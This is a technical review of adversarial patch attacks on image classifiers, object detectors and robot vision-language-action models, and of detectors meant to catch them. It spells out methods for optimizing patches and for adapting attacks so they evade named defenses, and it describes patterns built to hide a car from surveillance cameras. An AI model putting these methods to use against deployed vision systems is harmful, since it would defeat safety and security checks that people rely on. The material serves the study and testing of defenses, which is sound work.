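# Detecting adversarial patches: from saliency heuristics to certified detection

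## What a patch attack is and what a detector must do

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, often a printed sticker in the scene, whose pixels an attacker chooses so that a computer vision model makes a mistake. The best-known example comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). VGG16, a standard image classifier, labeled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. The researchers then put a printed sticker optimized for the class "toaster" on the table and took the picture again. VGG16 labeled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still there.

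A patch detector is software that examines the input to such a model and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a patch. It helps the detector that the attacker controls only part of the image and every pixel outside the patch is genuine. Whether that restriction makes detection tractable depends a good deal on its exact definition.

### The threat model

In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels by any amount inside one small region of an image but changes nothing outside it. Most work on adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, is instead about attackers who can change every pixel, but each only slightly. A common limit is 0.031 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is too little for a person to notice.

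In symbols, let x be the original image and let P be a mask of the same size that holds 1 wherever the attacker has control and 0 everywhere else. The attacker picks P from an allowed set and fills the region with content δ, and the model receives

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The first term keeps the original image outside the region and the second puts δ inside it. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, optimized their patches in this form. Apart from the requirement that δ consist of valid pixel values, all the restriction sits in the allowed set, which usually contains every square up to some largest size, at every position. That largest size, in pixels or as a share of the image, is the size bound. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, point out that an attacker who holds a square may leave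 some of its pixels alone, so a guarantee against squares also covers any other shape that fits inside one.

The restriction might help a defender because a patch can occupy only a limited number of positions. A square patch n pixels wide fits into a square image m pixels wide at (m − n + 1)² positions. For a patch of 42 × 42 pixels in an image of 299 × 299, about 2% of the area, that makes 66,564 positions. The patch holds 5,292 color values with 256 levels each, so it has 256 to the power of 5,292 possible contents. A defender can therefore check every position, but not every possible content. There is no such short list to check when the attacker may change every pixel a little.

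The patch model also suits physical attacks better. Someone who wants to fool a camera in the street usually has stickers or paint and an object to put them on, as Chiang and colleagues argue, and the object fills only part of the frame. The sticker can be conspicuous, because many systems run without anyone looking at each input. Brown and colleagues add that a passer-by who notices a patch may take it for art. The formula lets the attacker choose every pixel in the region exactly, whereas the printer, the lighting and the camera angle all alter what reaches the sensor. A defense that holds against every attack the formula allows therefore also holds against a real sticker, as long as there is only one and it stays within the size bound.

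### From stickers to robots and cars

Karmon and colleagues showed that a small patch can work without covering the main object. They placed the 42 × 42 square from the calculation above near the corners of the image. When they tuned a patch to one image and one position, shifting it by a single pixel restored the classifier's original label. So they drew a new image and a new position at random for every step of the optimization. With ordinary pixel values, the resulting patches produced the attackers' chosen label in 74.1% of trials on unfamiliar images and removed the original label in 78.9%. Their higher figures, up to 100%, come from patches with values outside the normal range of an image, which no printer could reproduce.

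The toaster sticker came from a more thorough version of the same procedure, called expectation over transformation. At each step the attacker draws a random image x, location l and transformation t (a rotation and a scale), pastes the patch p accordingly, and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the probability of the target class ŷ. Over many steps this maximizes the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)), where A is the pasting operation. The finished patch works on scenes the attacker has never seen, so one person can design it and others can print it. But it has to be bigger. According to Karmon and colleagues, it must cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, even when the attacker knows the network.

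Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimized a single patch on one model they could inspect and found that it also disrupted models they had not used to make it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a patch using only the opening frames of a robot's run, printed it at 18 × 18 cm and mounted it in the workspace of a real robot arm. Over 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. The patch was an ordinary print in an ordinary scene, although it faced the overhead camera almost squarely, which helps the attacker.

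There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that generates patterns meant to stop surveillance software from recognizing people and vehicles. Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and driven it past a Flock Safety license-plate camera. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen described running some 31 million tests and finding patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms in the trial. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that beating any single model is a solved problem and that the remaining task is to find one pattern that beats many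 at once.

The drive went less smoothly than the announcement suggested. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the bare Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen believes it saves a picture only at 75% or above. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, at some moments as if the pattern were not there. It failed to trigger only after the team also wrapped the windows, which left the driver unable to see out of them. The wrap barely fits the patch model because the single region it occupies is almost the whole car. A defender who blanks out that region also removes the car, and a defense that assumes a patch covers at most a few percent of the image may guarantee nothing against the wrap.

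### What the attacker wants and what the defender can return

The toaster sticker is a targeted attack because it forces one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The car wrap is meant to hide something from an object detector, a model that finds and labels objects in an image with boxes. In the robot's workspace, the attacker wants to cause a wrong movement. A defender must define harm before promising to detect it, and this gets harder across the three examples. With labels, the defender can check whether two of them match. A missing box leaves nothing to compare, and for a robot arm someone must decide how many centimeters off course is too many.

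Defenses also differ in what they return. Some raise an alarm and leave the decision to a person or a backup system. Others try to return the correct label despite the patch, so that the system can keep running. A third group erases or smooths the suspicious region and passes the cleaned image to the original model, which may still misclassify it.

A defense that works by raising an alarm must do so whenever a patch has made the model's label wrong. It can ignore a patch that leaves the label correct, because that patch does no damage. It must also stay silent on nearly all ordinary images, which are full of posters, logos and patterned shirts, because people will stop acting on alarms if most of them are false.

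### Attackers who know the defense

A detector can look excellent against patches designed without knowledge of it, so the serious test is an adaptive attack, which is optimized against the specific defense. Such tests usually assume white-box access. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defense, but not the random numbers that the defense may draw when it runs. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a defense that works only while its design stays secret will eventually stop working.

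The simplest adaptive attack uses gradient descent. The attacker defines an objective that is high when the model is wrong and the detector raises no alarm, computes how it responds to a small change in each pixel of the patch (the gradient), adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. This is harder when a defense contains a step with no useful gradient, as many do. For example, if a defense blanks every pixel whose suspicion score passes a threshold, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden, large one, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to adjust the pixels.

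Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward-pass approximation. Call the classifier f and the defensive step g, and suppose that g leaves most of an image roughly as it was, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the forward computation f(g(x)) exactly, defense included. Only when working backward to get the gradient does the attacker pretend that g does nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

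Each step is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. If g changes the image too much for this to work, the attacker can replace it with any smooth function that resembles it. The attacker must use the replacement only in the backward pass; when Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed outright. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, recommends the same method for any defense that denoises its input. Against defenses that randomize, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. This is expectation over transformation again, but here the defense supplies the transformations.

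Researchers have used these tools to break many published defenses. Of nine defenses at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven appeared robust because attackers could not use their gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. Researchers responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke all thirteen of the newer defenses they examined, using well-known techniques. Almost all of these defenses had come with adaptive tests, but the original authors had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

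Defenses against patches did no better. Chiang and colleagues tested two that clean the image before classification. Local Gradient Smoothing, which dampens areas where neighboring pixels differ sharply, kept accuracy at 78% against 42 × 42 patches when the attack ignored the defense, but accuracy fell to 14% when the attack took the smoothing into account. Digital Watermarking masks areas where the model's output is unusually sensitive to the pixels, and an attack using backward-pass approximation cut its accuracy from 56% to 13%. The attacker in these tests could place patches only in the corners of the image, so one who could place them anywhere would presumably have lowered accuracy further.

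Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack. That conclusion has started to look doubtful. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as exercises, though only 9 of 51 in the messier code that researchers had released. Those results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. If some obscure defenses have gone unbroken because attacking them takes expert labor, they are becoming easier to break.

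### What tests and proofs establish

One working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A patch defense can therefore be measured by the share of test images on which no allowed patch, at any allowed position, causes harm. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a realistic network. Running attacks gives an upper bound, because every image an attack breaks is excluded from the share, while an image that survives may still fall to a better attack. A proof gives a lower bound, because it covers every patch within the size limit.

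Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 unattacked images correctly, and a detector raises an alarm on 40 of those 800. The false alarm rate, the share of correctly labeled, unattacked images that raise an alarm, is 40 in 800, or 5%. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model labels correctly. Here it is 80% if the 40 images with alarms count as correct and 76% if they do not, and papers differ on this. Suppose also that for 70 of the remaining 760 images, the best available attack finds a patch that produces a wrong label without raising an alarm. At most 690 images, or 69%, are then safe. If a proof certifies 600 of these, certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both labeled correctly and certified, is 60%. The other 90 images have no known successful attack, but also no proof that one is impossible. A stronger attack could therefore lower the 69% to 60%,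 but no further unless it uses a patch larger than the proof assumed.

Certified accuracy can mislead when reported alone. A detector that raises an alarm on every image misses no harmful patch, which is trivial to prove. If images with alarms count as correct, its certified accuracy in this example is 80%, the highest possible, but its false alarm rate is 100%.

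## Detectors that look for unusual gradients and saliency

Many early patch defenses assume that a patch strong enough to control a prediction leaves a detectable trace. A patch that covers 2% of an image and still decides its label must affect the network far more than a region of the same size in an ordinary photograph does. Gradient-based optimization also tends to fill the patch with harsh, noisy color. A defender can therefore measure how sharply neighboring pixel values differ, or measure saliency, which is how much each part of the image influences the network's output. Papers confusingly call both measurements "gradients".

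The premise that adversarial patches leave an unusual trace in gradients or saliency came from observing patches whose makers were not trying to hide them. If it held for every patch, detection would take little computation, because the trace would show where the patch is and the detector would not have to check every position.

### Erasing the suspicious region

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) compares a patch to a watermark that the defender must remove. In a natural photograph, the pixels that influence the label are scattered, whereas a patch produces a dense cluster of them. The defense, called Digital Watermarking, computes a saliency map for the network's predicted label and keeps only the pixels above a threshold. It then fills small holes, discards connected areas below a minimum size, and blacks out the remaining areas in the image. The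 network then classifies the masked image.

On 400 ImageNet photographs, with patches covering 2% of the image, this defense undid 98% of the successful targeted attacks that aimed for 90% confidence, but only 63% of the untargeted ones. Hayes had stopped the untargeted attack as soon as the label was wrong, so those patches were barely strong enough to change the label, and their saliency was weaker.

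An unattacked photograph also has a most salient region, which is usually the object itself. Digital Watermarking caused errors on 12% of clean images in Hayes's test. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) tested the same defense in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, using a different network and the full ImageNet validation set, and clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy with the defense was higher, at 67.7%, on images with a 42 × 42 patch.

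Naseer and colleagues looked for the trace in the pixels instead. Their defense, Local Gradient Smoothing, replaces the image x with

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ g(x))

where g(x) measures how sharply each pixel differs from its horizontal and vertical neighbors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. Applied everywhere, the formula would damage ordinary edges. The defense therefore divides g into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and sets it to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less, which leaves those parts of the image untouched. Elsewhere it darkens each pixel in proportion to its sharpness. The product λg cannot exceed 1, so at the recommended λ of 2.3 any pixel with a g above about 0.43 turns black.

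Clean accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.1%. Under attack with 42 × 42 patches, accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 11.0% without a defense. Naseer and colleagues also attacked their defense with backward-pass approximation, which succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% on the undefended network. They attributed the lower success rate to the smoothing, which leaves almost no activity inside the patch for the attacker to exploit.

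### Why both defenses broke

Chiang and colleagues used the same networks as the original papers and first came close to the published results with an ordinary gradient attack. They then changed only what the attacker knew. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under attack.

| Patch size | Local Gradient Smoothing, attack ignores it | Local Gradient Smoothing, attack accounts for it | Digital Watermarking, attack ignores it | Digital Watermarking, attack accounts for it |
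|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Backward-pass approximation, which computes gradients as if the defense did nothing, worked against Digital Watermarking because the defense changes only the areas it paints black. When the mask covers the patch, the approximation still passes a gradient to the hidden pixels, so the attacker can keep changing them until the mask leaves enough of the patch uncovered for the attack to work.

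Local Gradient Smoothing needed a different attack. It darkens the patch heavily, so computing gradients as if it did nothing is a poor approximation. The attacker keeps adding contrast that the next forward pass removes, which probably largely explains why this approach succeeded only 18% of the time. Chiang and colleagues instead differentiated the smoothing formula itself. The step that selects blocks has no useful gradient, but the multiplication by 1 − λg(x) does, and the attacker can use it to predict how a change in contrast will alter the smoothed pixel. With this gradient, they found patches that still worked after smoothing. They also counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen label.

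Patches in the corners were enough to fool the classifier, as Karmon and colleagues had also found, because a classifier combines evidence from the whole image. Placing the patches in the corners also rules out the possibility that they caused errors by hiding the object. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, Chiang and colleagues let the attacker place the patch anywhere. With 5 × 5 patches, accuracy under Local Gradient Smoothing fell from 22.1% to 0.5% when the attack accounted for the defense, compared with 0.4% with no defense.

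Hayes had already broken Digital Watermarking in a different way in the original paper. The attacker still changed 2% of the pixels but could scatter them over a larger area, so they no longer formed a dense cluster. The share of successful attacks that the defense undid fell from 98% to 73% when the area was 10% of the image, and to 4.6% when it was the whole image. A defender could have dismissed the 4.6% result because scattering pixels across the whole image violates the patch model. The attacks by Chiang and colleagues stayed inside one small square, and their paper also proposed a defense with a proof.

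Local Gradient Smoothing has been broken, but *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that it is the most resistant to backward-pass approximation of the defenses against localized attacks. The claim may be true, but an attacker who can differentiate the smoothing has no reason to use the approximation.

### Testing what a region does

Digital Watermarking and Local Gradient Smoothing clean the image without reporting an attack. SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) does report attacks, and it tests a region's effect on the classifier instead of relying on the region's appearance. It targets universal patches, which make the classifier give almost any image the same label. Pasting such a patch onto other photographs should therefore give them that label too.

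SentiNet first uses Grad-CAM to map the image regions that support the predicted label. Because these regions may include ordinary objects as well as a patch, SentiNet also classifies segments of the image separately, takes the two most confident other labels, and subtracts the regions that support them. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many change to the label predicted for the original image. A large region could change labels just by covering things up, so SentiNet also pastes noise of the same shape and records the network's average confidence. A patch stands out because it changes the label of most images, whereas noise in its place leaves the network confident. SentiNet sets the boundary for an alarm using only clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

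Chou and colleagues placed the toaster patch on 400 images, covering about a quarter of each. It fooled the network on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of those while falsely flagging 4.8% of clean images. On video of a printed patch, it detected 93.7% of the patched frames and falsely flagged 9.8% of the clean ones. Each check took about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow for driving.

Chou and colleagues also attacked the heat map, on which the rest of SentiNet depends. They could not use a patch in one corner to move the map's bright area to another corner; in their example, the bright area stayed near the patch. They then optimized patches to both fool the network and shrink the heat map, trying a range of weights for the two goals. At the best weighting, about 10% of attempts achieved both. They took this as evidence that a patch cannot easily be both effective and inconspicuous. But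 the result also shows that such patches exist, and an attacker can discard the failures before printing anything. The experiment tested attacks on the heat map alone, not on all of SentiNet at once.

More basically, the test can miss a patch tuned to a single image, because the patch may do nothing when pasted onto the 100 other images and so look harmless. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such patches may pose a challenge, and Karmon and colleagues' most specialized patches were of this kind. Large patches can also escape detection. When a patch covered more than about 35% of the image, making it partly transparent took it below the alarm boundary, and the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time.

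### Training a detector on what denoising removes

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, went back to the pixels but let a small network learn what the trace looks like. They denoise the image x with a wavelet method, which separates fine detail from coarse structure, and subtract the result:

R(x) = x − D(x)

The residual R(x) contains the fine detail that the denoiser D removed. In clean images it consists mostly of faint edges, while an ordinary patch shows up as a bright block. The small network labels each residual as clean or attacked. Very small patches might leave too little residual to detect, so the system also raises an alarm when the classifier's two highest scores are too close together.

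The researchers trained the detector on CIFAR-10 images with weak attacks that could change each pixel in the patch by at most 16 steps out of 255, and it generalized well to stronger attacks. With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, the false alarm rate was close to zero for patches with no limit on pixel values and 26% for patches limited to 8 steps. Here too, the weaker patches were harder to detect, although they fooled the classifier on only 16% of images, compared with 82% for the unlimited patches.

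An attacker with full knowledge of the system, using an approximate gradient for the denoiser, produced the chosen wrong label without an alarm in 32% of attempts at random positions. By trying 40 positions per image, the attacker succeeded on 87.8% of images. Even an attacker with no knowledge of the detector could benefit from choosing the position. When Arvinte and colleagues searched over positions with an ordinary attack, only 8% of images had no position at which a patch escaped. A stricter confidence requirement raised that share to about half, but with false alarms on 17% of clean images. Detection rates averaged over random positions are therefore a poor measure of protection against an attacker who picks the best one.

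The patches that escaped the informed search had smoother textures and gentler color changes than ordinary ones. Arvinte and colleagues called them almost natural.

### Many thresholds instead of one

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) attribute much of this fragility to fixed thresholds. If a detector flags regions where activity exceeds some level, an attacker who knows the level can design a patch that keeps activity just below it. Many detectors also assume there is only one patch. Instead of using one fixed threshold, SpaNN measures how the pattern of activity changes as the threshold moves.

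SpaNN adds up the channels of the network's first convolutional layer output to get one activity value per location. It then applies 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the maximum, and at each one marks the locations whose activity reaches it. A clustering algorithm groups neighboring marks. For every threshold, SpaNN records the number of marked locations, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that average varies between clusters. These 80 numbers form four curves, which a small trained network turns into a score between 0 and 1. The calculation does not depend on the number of patches, so extra patches do not make it slower.

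On test sets with equal numbers of clean and patched ImageNet photographs, SpaNN correctly classified 96.7% as clean or patched when the patched ones had one effective patch, 96.6% when they had two and 97.3% when they had four. Themis, an earlier detector with fixed thresholds that assumes a single patch, did slightly better with one patch, at 97.7%, but dropped to 63.9% with two and 57.8% with four. Against single patches meant to hide things from an object detector, SpaNN reached 90.2% on the INRIA photographs of people and 86.1% on the more varied Pascal VOC set. Those tests used a natural-looking patch that SpaNN had not seen in training. SpaNN needs retraining for each new setting, which its designers call its main limitation.

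*Saliuitl*, also published in 2025 by Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, starts with the same kind of detector and tries to repair the image after an alarm. It lowers the threshold step by step and fills in the marked regions from their surroundings, until the label changes or half the image has been replaced. For ImageNet images with four patches, it restored the original label in 84.4% of successful attacks and spoiled 0.9% of the corresponding clean predictions. With triangular patches, it restored only 50.7% and spoiled 6.1%. These recovery rates also depend on the repair, so they do not show how often the detector raised an alarm. They are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best alarm threshold separately for each type of attack, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold in advance.

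Both systems faced much the same adaptive attack. The attacker minimizes

(1 − γ) · (attack loss) + γ · (detection score)

where the attack loss is low when the patch works and γ, between 0 and 0.95, sets the priority of staying hidden. For each of seven values of γ, the researchers trained five patches. As γ rose, detection got worse, but the patches lost their effect on the undefended object detector faster. The researchers concluded that both defenses are robust to an informed attacker.

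That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment covered only single-patch attacks on object detection, using the INRIA photographs. It left out image classification and attacks with several patches, which both systems were designed to handle. The SpaNN results also omit the figure that matters to a defender, the share of images on which a patch works without raising an alarm. They give the share on which a patch works and the share on which it raises an alarm, but the missing figure can't be calculated from these because the detection rate includes patches that fail.

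The adaptive attack on SpaNN may also have used a poor gradient. Thresholding and clustering have no useful gradient, and the SpaNN paper does not explain how the attacker obtained one. If the gradient was poor, a higher γ would mostly have weakened the patch without helping the attacker hide it, and the result would have looked much like robustness. Chiang and colleagues broke Local Gradient Smoothing with a better gradient, which shows how much the gradient can change such a result. Patches trained only against SpaNN also evaded Themis and another detector, Jedi, far more often than expected from those detectors' own adaptive tests, so several of these detectors apparently depend on related traces.

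### What an attacker gives up to hide the trace

The easiest way for an attacker to make a patch harder to detect is to stop making it stronger than it needs to be. A patch that makes the network classify an image as a toaster with 99% confidence is more conspicuous than one that barely changes the label, but both cause an error. The weaker patch is less reliable, because it may fail when the lighting or camera angle changes. This matters to an attacker who puts a sticker in the street, but hardly at all to one who edits the image file.

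An attacker who makes a patch smooth has fewer values to choose. If the attacker sets the colors of a 42 × 42 patch only at every third pixel in each direction and blends between them, there are 588 free values instead of 5,292, which is still a very large space to search. Arvinte and colleagues found patches roughly this smooth for most of their images. Newer attacks are also designed to make patches hard for people to see. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) choose both the position and the content of a patch for this purpose, although a detector may still find a patch that people overlook.

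An attacker can evade SentiNet by making a patch that can't be reused across images. That limitation matters to someone who wants to print one sticker and use it everywhere, but not to someone attacking a single image or a fixed camera with a predictable view.

This research does not prove that an attacker must accept any of these tradeoffs. The experiments with SentiNet and SpaNN show that particular optimization methods had trouble meeting both goals on particular networks, and a better method could do so more often. However, restoring the original pixels under a harmful patch would change the label, and the attacker cannot avoid this. Saliency is an imperfect measure of that property because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the score for "toaster" climbs steeply as the patch takes shape and then levels off. Changing any pixel of the finished patch slightly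 has almost no effect, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the whole patch would bring back "banana".

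## Learned patch segmentation and removal

Saliency is a poor guide to patches that make objects disappear. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, point out that on a saliency map for an object detector, such a patch looks much like the background. Many defenses for object detectors therefore leave the search to a separate program. It marks every pixel that it takes for part of a patch, which gives a mask M̂ with 1 at the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The defense then overwrites the marked pixels and runs the original object detector on the result. If it paints them black, the object detector receives

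x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − M̂)

Segmenting and masking out a patch does not require retraining the object detector, and a perfect mask would completely remove the attacker's influence. But the segmentation model also takes the attacker's pixels as input, so the attacker may be able to attack it too.

Researchers usually score these defenses by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when an object detector misses objects or draws boxes where there are none. In most of these tests, a box counts as correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

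### A segmenter trained against its own attacks

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, to separate patch pixels from genuine ones. They first trained it on 55,000 images containing patches optimized against an object detector. An attacker could also fool a segmenter trained only on these images, so they added a second stage of training. They placed patches at random positions in the training images, optimized them to make the segmenter's mask as wrong as possible, and trained it to mark those patches too. This stage needs no human labels, because the patch locations are already known, and it is faster because it doesn't involve the object detector.

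The last step, shape completion, assumes that the patch is a square s pixels wide. It compares the segmenter's mask M̂ with the mask Q of every such square in the image and fills in each square for which

d(M̂, Q) ≤ γs²

where d counts the pixels on which the two masks differ and γ sets the tolerance. If the segmenter has mislabeled at most γs² pixels, the true patch is one of these squares, and the final mask covers all of it. With γ at 0.2 and a 100 × 100 patch, the segmenter could get 2,000 pixels wrong. This is a real guarantee, but only for the completion step. Nothing limits how many pixels an attacker can make the segmenter mislabel. The defense also doesn't know s or the right γ in advance. It tries several widths, from 25 to 125 pixels on the COCO photographs of everyday scenes, and raises γ until at least one square qualifies. The guarantee then covers only errors within the tolerance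 at which the search stopped.

On 1,000 COCO photographs without patches, average precision (AP) was 49.0% with or without the defense. Patches of 100 × 100 pixels lowered it to 14.4% on the undefended object detector and 45.0% on the defended one. When Liu and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline, using approximate gradients for the thresholds, AP was still 44.0%. With Local Gradient Smoothing, AP fell from 35.2% to 15.9% when the attack was designed to counter it. Most of the robustness came from training the segmenter against attacks aimed at it. Without this training or shape completion, AP under adaptive attack was 18.7%. The training raised it to 40.5%, and shape completion raised it to 44.0%.

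The segmenter was much weaker against patches that don't look like noise. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) describes using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. It reports that these patches got past Segment and Complete, possibly because the segmenter was trained only on noise patches. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the defense covered at least half of a patch. It did so for every noise patch, but for under 2% of patches in five of six natural-looking designs. Training the segmenter against attacks on itself had not prevented this, presumably because adjusting pixels freely by gradient descent produces more noise rather than natural-looking pictures.

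### Cues that don't depend on the picture

Jedi, a defense by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), looks for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are. If a share pᵢ of the pixels has value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A window of a single color has entropy 0, and one in which all 256 gray levels are equally common has entropy 8. The patches that Tarchoun and colleagues collected had a mean entropy about 30% higher than that of crops from natural photographs. When they optimized a patch starting from a uniform color, its entropy soon passed the average for natural crops and approached that of random noise.

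Jedi keeps the windows whose entropy exceeds a threshold, which it computes from clean images and adjusts for each new image. It discards scattered windows because these usually come from ordinary edges. A small network trained on patch outlines completes the patch's shape, and Jedi paints over the region using the surrounding pixels. Across three test sets, it located between 87% and 93% of patches with an intersection over union above 0.5. For natural-looking patches on the INRIA photographs, the figure was 38.8%, compared with 73.1% for Local Gradient Smoothing. Tarchoun and colleagues also tried an attack that limits the patch's entropy. The resulting patches escaped detection but lost much of their effect.

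Jedi repairs the image but does not flag attacks. Byrd Victorica and colleagues turned it into a detector by classifying the image before and after the repair and raising an alarm if the label changed.

PAD uses two cues that are supposed to hold whatever the patch depicts. The first is mutual information, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), which measures how much knowing window A reduces the uncertainty about its neighbor B. A patch is largely unrelated to its surroundings, unlike adjacent parts of a real scene. The second cue, from image forensics, is how much each pixel changes when PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality levels, because a region from a different source often has a different compression history. PAD averages the two maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated specks. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, then outlines segments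 precisely, and PAD blacks out every segment that lies mostly within the marked area.

The reasoning behind PAD's first cue implies that mutual information should be low around a patch, but the published formulas keep the windows with the highest values. The main text does not explain this reversal. Mutual information estimated from small windows tends to be too high for busy textures, so PAD may be measuring something closer to Jedi's entropy than its rationale suggests.

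PAD worked better than the older defenses on natural-looking patches. Against the six designs, Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, had an average precision of 48% to 74% without a defense and 68% to 89% with PAD. Jing and colleagues expect the compression cue to be weaker for printed patches, because the same camera records both the patch and the scene.

NutNet, a defense by Lin and colleagues, detects patches without relying on a description of them. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Lin and colleagues trained it only on clean images, so it should reconstruct a patch badly, and the reconstruction error shows where the patch is. NutNet processes the image in blocks about as large as a typical patch, since a small patch has little influence on the reconstruction of a whole photograph. Autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs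 well, so Lin and colleagues deliberately damaged the network's ability to produce anything except normal image content. To evade detection, an attacker would have to make the network reproduce the patch, which this damage is meant to prevent.

NutNet has about 5,000 parameters, compared with about a million for the segmenter in Segment and Complete. Lin and colleagues report that it raised AP from 49.3% to 72.6% under attacks that hide objects. Under attacks that make the detector detect objects that don't exist, where a lower AP is better, it cut AP from 80.1% to 2.0%. It added 8% to the running time and reduced clean performance by 0.4%.

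*AntiStyler*, presented at CVPR 2026, aims for a faster defense. It masks pixels that have the "random" style typical of attacks, then cleans up the mask with spatial filters.

### Testing the defenses side by side

Each of these defenses did well in its designers' own tests, but those tests used different patches, positions and settings. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs, producing 94,000 images. The attacker knew the object detector but, in the main test, did not know the defense. For attacks meant to hide people from the detector, the researchers put a patch on every person in the photograph.

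The table gives AP for people for the nine defenses that have no proofs. The worst case is the lowest AP across all combinations of attack and object detector. The clean figures come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defense | How it finds the patch | Clean | Attacked, mean | Attacked, worst case | When the attack accounts for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
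| None | – | 92.7% | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | Reconstruction error | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | Mutual information, recompression | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% | Vulnerable |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Sharp pixel differences | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% | Smooth patches bypass it |
| Ad-YOLO | Extra "patch" class in an object detector | 92.7% | 63.1% | 26.6% | Vulnerable |
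| Segment and Complete | Trained segmenter | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Entropy | 87.9% | 58.9% | 19.0% | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal activity | 91.0% | 56.7% | 6.4% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Text-guided diffusion model | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% | More robust than NutNet |

DIFFender uses one text prompt to locate the patch and another to restore the image underneath. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt parts of it because the published code was incomplete, so its low score may be partly due to their reconstruction. They also changed Local Gradient Smoothing to erase the regions it finds instead of smoothing them, because many newer patches are already smooth enough to survive smoothing.

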